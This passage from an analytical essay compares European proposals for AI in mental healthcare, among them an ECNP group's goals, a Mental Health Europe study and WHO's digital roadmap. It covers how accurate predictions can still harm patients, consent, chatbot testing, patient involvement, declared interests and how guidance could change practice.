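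The first area overlaps heavily with the group's fourth goal. But the group's goals don't include training clinicians or paying for tools, and a validated tool won't help a hospital that can't afford it or whose staff can't use it. The four areas concern how to evaluate and introduce AI, so they don't cover building predictive models and digital twins, which the group plans to do.

The study that Gooding and colleagues wrote for the advocacy organisation Mental Health Europe in December 2024 makes more specific recommendations than the ECNP group does. Two of its three authors are legal scholars and the third is a policy officer at the organisation. They worked from existing literature and didn't need to find a compromise among 20 people, which may explain the difference. They want an independent body to monitor the misuse of AI in mental healthcare and deal with complaints. Developers and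 healthcare providers would have to report errors and harm. AI systems could not pass mental health data to insurers, employers or advertisers without explicit consent, and the law would restrict what police and immigration authorities receive. Most of this requires legislation, whereas researchers and hospitals could start on much of the ECNP group's plan themselves.

The World Health Organization's European office has a plan for governments, the *Digital mental health roadmap for the WHO European Region* (WHO, 2026), which covers online therapy, mobile apps and AI from 2027 to 2035. According to Healthstat, WHO presented the roadmap on 17 November 2026 and asked governments to ensure that digital services meet standards of safety, quality, ethics and data protection. Digital care is already spreading, and in one survey the share of countries with an organised telepsychiatry programme rose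 from 7% in 2015 to 42% in 2023.

Work on the roadmap goes back at least to a meeting in Porto in September 2023. Mental Health Europe's *Towards a Roadmap on Digitalisation in Mental Health* (2023) lists European networks and experts from nine countries among the participants. WHO, which has far more staff than the ECNP group, took more than three years after that meeting to finish the document. The group's three-year plan also includes new data infrastructure and digital twins, so it looks optimistic by comparison.

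| Proposal | Starts from | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The ECNP group's five goals | Patient data and predictive models | Researchers and hospitals |
| Linardon and colleagues | Evidence and safety | Researchers, clinicians, regulators and health services |
| Gooding and colleagues | Patients' rights and needs | Mainly lawmakers |
| WHO's roadmap | Access to care | Governments |

Two more proposals date from 2026: a review in *Science* by Nils Opel and Michael Breakspear, and recommendations from a WHO-supported workshop at TU Delft.

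The agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people and organisations were involved in several of them. Opel and Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg co-wrote the *Recommendations of the ECNP Digital Network* on mental health apps, and Meyer-Lindenberg also co-wrote the *Lancet Psychiatry* paper with 19 others. Mental Health Europe took part in WHO's meeting in Porto.

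### Biology or living conditions

The group comes from a brain-research association, so it naturally begins with patient data and predictive models. Gooding and colleagues are wary of this approach. They point out that most AI in the field is meant to detect or diagnose a disorder, which focuses attention on individuals who need an expert's help. They think this gives biology too much weight, makes people seem responsible for their own mental health, and neglects poverty, relationships and living conditions, where they would rather put resources. They also warn against "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has an easy technological fix.

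The weak results of brain-scan models for depression give some support to proposals that emphasize social information, but they don't show that social information would predict depression any better. The two approaches can also be combined, since a model can use rent arrears as easily as the thickness of the cortex.

Adding social data can also make a model worse. In the Israeli study of treatment-resistant depression, the model that used socioeconomic status missed poorer patients more often. One possible reason is that the study counted patients as treatment-resistant only if they reached a third line of treatment. Someone who gave up after the first drug because appointments were hard to fit around work would not have been counted, so poverty could have appeared to lower the risk of treatment resistance.

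The two sides also disagree about what predictions are for. A prediction is most useful when a service has help that works but not enough for everyone. Suppose 40 patients in a city tend to relapse when they are about to lose their homes. If the city has ten emergency flats, a good forecast could help decide who needs one first. If it has none, the forecast can't help patients get housing, and the money for the model might have been better spent on a flat.

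Gooding and colleagues see a role for AI in a more social approach, in which software connects people with peers or helps to train and supervise staff. One of their examples is MOST, a platform for people aged 12 to 25 that combines therapeutic tools with a moderated peer network and support from clinicians. The group's third goal could include such a platform, but its wording, "adaptive, personalised interventions", suggests software for one patient at a time.

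They also worry that exaggerated claims for AI divert money from care, and they want developers to prove that a product meets a real need. Linardon and colleagues call for comparative trials, which could test this if they compared a tool with another use of the same money, such as an extra nurse. A trial that compares the tool only with usual care can't show whether the nurse would have helped patients more.

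### When an accurate prediction harms a patient

In ECNP's goals, the quality of a model is largely a technical matter. Gooding and colleagues also ask what happens to the patient after an alarm. A suicide warning could lead to a phone call, but also to involuntary treatment or a visit from the police. They cite a Canadian case in which US border officials received information about a person's attempted suicide. Canada's privacy commissioner found that the disclosure was unauthorised.

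If an insurer raises premiums for people who a model predicts will develop a mental health problem, better data wouldn't prevent this harm, because a more accurate model would only make the discrimination more precise. The group's goal of "fairness" therefore has to cover how institutions use predictions, as well as whether the model is equally accurate for men and women.

The net-benefit calculation from the section on testing shows where patients' views could enter the framework. That test, with 16 correct and 196 false alarms among 1,000 people, was worth using if an alarm led only to a phone call. Suppose instead that an alarm can lead to involuntary treatment, and that patients would accept this only at a risk of 20% or more. Each false alarm then counts a quarter as much as a correct one, and the net benefit is

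$$\frac{16}{1000} - \frac{196}{1000} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = -0.033$$

or −33 per 1,000. The test is exactly as accurate as before, but using it would now do more harm than good. Statisticians can calculate the net benefit, but they have no special authority on how bad it is to be detained by mistake. People who have been detained should help to set the threshold.

The proposals are harder to reconcile on consent. Gooding and colleagues want people to opt in to AI systems, and accept an opt-out only where an opt-in isn't feasible. The European Health Data Space will use an opt-out for research, which suits the group's first goal because most people never change a default. An opt-in for training data would respect patients' choices more clearly but leave researchers with fewer and less representative records. The group will have to take a position because its data infrastructure depends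 on both patients' trust and their records.

### Starting with the chatbots people already use

The group has a good case for starting with general-purpose chatbots rather than biology or social causes. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, while no psychiatric digital twin has yet guided treatment in a trial. If the group wants to affect many patients within three years, chatbots are more urgent than digital twins.

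The other proposals cover publicly available chatbots more fully than the group's plan does. The safety tests that Linardon and colleagues want could apply to any chatbot, and Gooding and colleagues mention the risk that publicly available ones give harmful advice or a false sense of security. But Gooding and colleagues' study predates the Therabot trial, and their claim that chatbots merely imitate empathy doesn't show whether people feel better after using one.

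The argument against starting with a general benchmark is that others are better equipped to build one. AI companies have their users' conversations, and Transluce and OpenAI have already published large tests, so another general benchmark from a small European group would add little.

However, the group has hospitals and universities in several countries and could use them for two inexpensive projects. One is to test chatbots in the languages that European patients speak, since a chatbot that does well in English may not do well in Hungarian or Romanian. If the group translated 200 test conversations into five languages and two clinicians each spent ten minutes grading every conversation, the grading would take about 333 hours, or less than 18 hours for each of the 19 members. They would need some outside help with languages, but not a large grant.

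The other project is to ask patients about their chatbot use. If clinicians at each of eight hospitals asked 50 people with new psychosis the same few questions, the group would have answers from 400 patients within a year or so. Even a simple count would be useful, because nobody knows how many psychiatric patients confide in chatbots or how many have stopped a treatment on a chatbot's advice. The answers couldn't show whether chatbots contributed to the illness.

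### How much influence patients would have

All the proposals favour involving patients, but they differ on what this means. Gooding and colleagues want people with lived experience to be involved from the time the problem is defined, to have leading roles and to be paid fairly. They regard this as an ethical necessity and say explicitly that it is more than a required round of "stakeholder engagement". Linardon and colleagues include patients' voices in one of their four areas. ECNP's published goals mention patient outcomes but not patients' participation, although the group has one member from a patient organisation, Peter Keri of GAMIAN-Europe.

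One member can raise points that the others have missed, but would have little power in a vote. If the group used the Delphi method and adopted every proposal that at least 75% of its 19 members supported, Keri would need four allies to block one. The group could add patients to the voting panel, or report their votes separately so that readers can see when patients and researchers disagree. Separate reporting would need no extra resources, and it would be especially informative for questions such as the threshold for an alarm.

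WHO (2025) describes a more ambitious process, in which people with lived experience helped to steer an earlier roadmap on mental health services. One participant said the process had proved that such people can be "heard and treated as equal partners". The participant was speaking at a launch event, where criticism is unlikely, but the example shows that an official body can develop guidance in this way.

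### Independence and declared interests

ECNP calls itself an independent scientific association that offers companies and researchers a "neutral, precompetitive platform". Precompetitive work deals with problems that companies share, such as how to measure a symptom, before they compete to sell products. ECNP can be neutral between competing companies and still have an interest in the whole field's success. Its *Invitation to industry* for the meeting in Nice asks companies to "help shape the next generation of evidence-based AI solutions". Patient organisations and regulators will also attend, and developers have knowledge that the group needs. But a framework should also allow for the conclusion that a hospital doesn't need a certain kind of AI, and participants are less likely to reach that conclusion at a meeting about how to turn AI into effective tools.

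The group's web page gives the members' institutions but no declarations of interest. This is common for a list of members and doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding something. The list names Jannis Pasoglou's employer, the company Aidvance. Contributors to the other proposals also have interests. Hannah van Kolfschooten, who co-wrote the Mental Health Europe study, discloses that she is a consultant to Health Action International, which campaigns for strict rules on medical AI. If the ECNP group publishes its framework in a medical journal, the journal will normally require declarations, but it would be better to publish them before the work starts.

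Declarations of interest mostly cover money and employment, but the members' more important interest may be scientific. Several have spent years working on normative models, predictive models or prompts, and would naturally like these to succeed. Their record is partly reassuring, because they contributed to some of the field's most sceptical findings. Hahn worked on the critical test of depression classifiers, Marquand on the test of depression subtypes, and Kambeitz on the test of schizophrenia models.

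People this critical of their own methods can probably write demanding tests. They may be less inclined to ask whether psychiatry should spend its money on something else, since researchers tend to respond to a failed model by looking for better data. To address this, the group could let members who build digital twins advise on the standard for them but not vote on it, and ask outsiders such as Gooding and colleagues to review the draft.

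### How guidance could change practice

An earlier ECNP project, the Neuroscience-based Nomenclature, shows how hard it is to tell whether a scientific association's advice has changed practice. It names psychiatric drugs by how they act in the brain instead of by the disorder they were first used for. For example, doctors prescribe sertraline for anxiety as well as depression, so "serotonin reuptake inhibitor" is a less confusing name for it than "antidepressant".

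ECNP reports 150,000 downloads of the nomenclature, which is a lot for a specialist publication and shows that ECNP can reach people far beyond its own committees. The figure does not measure the effect on practice, because some people will have downloaded the nomenclature more than once, others may never have opened it, and a doctor who likes the new names may work with prescribing software that still uses the old ones. Measuring that effect would require counting the names in patient records, leaflets or research papers over several years.

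The AI framework would face the same problem, and downloads would be an even poorer measure of its success. A psychiatrist can start using a new drug name right away but can't make a company run an external validation, so the group needs to persuade organisations more than individual readers.

ECNP could begin with its own two journals, *European Neuropsychopharmacology* and *Neuroscience Applied*. Their editors could require every paper on a predictive model to report calibration and a test on outside patients. Researchers would have to comply to publish there, and no new law would be needed. ECNP also has an online teaching site with 12 courses and 46 webinars. The site attracts 4,600 users a month from 88 countries, but it gets only 11,000 monthly views, or about 2.4 per user, so few of them can be studying intensively.

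Hospitals are probably the next most promising route, because they can refuse to buy a product. A short list of questions for a tender would be more useful to them than a long statement of principles. The questions could cover where the developer tested the tool, what staff should do after an alarm and who pays for supervision. National societies such as Germany's DGPPN could translate the list and adapt it to local rules.

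Regulators have more power but need more specific proposals. The European Medicines Agency's acceptance of digital twins in Alzheimer's trials is a helpful precedent. The agency accepted one statistical method for one purpose, without endorsing digital twins in general, and companies could then plan trials around it. Francesca Edelmann, the member from the British regulator, could tell the group early whether a proposed standard is precise enough for an official to apply.

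Political support alone may not achieve much. In June 2023 the European Commission adopted a "comprehensive approach" to mental health, which recognised it as a concern for education, employment, digital policy and justice as well as health services. Mental Health Europe's *Stronger Together* (2026) calls the approach a turning point and says it created momentum. But the Commission's approach isn't binding, and nearly three years later Mental Health Europe was still campaigning for a full European strategy. For the ECNP group, a requirement in a few journals or hospital tenders might change practice sooner than an appearance at the European Parliament.
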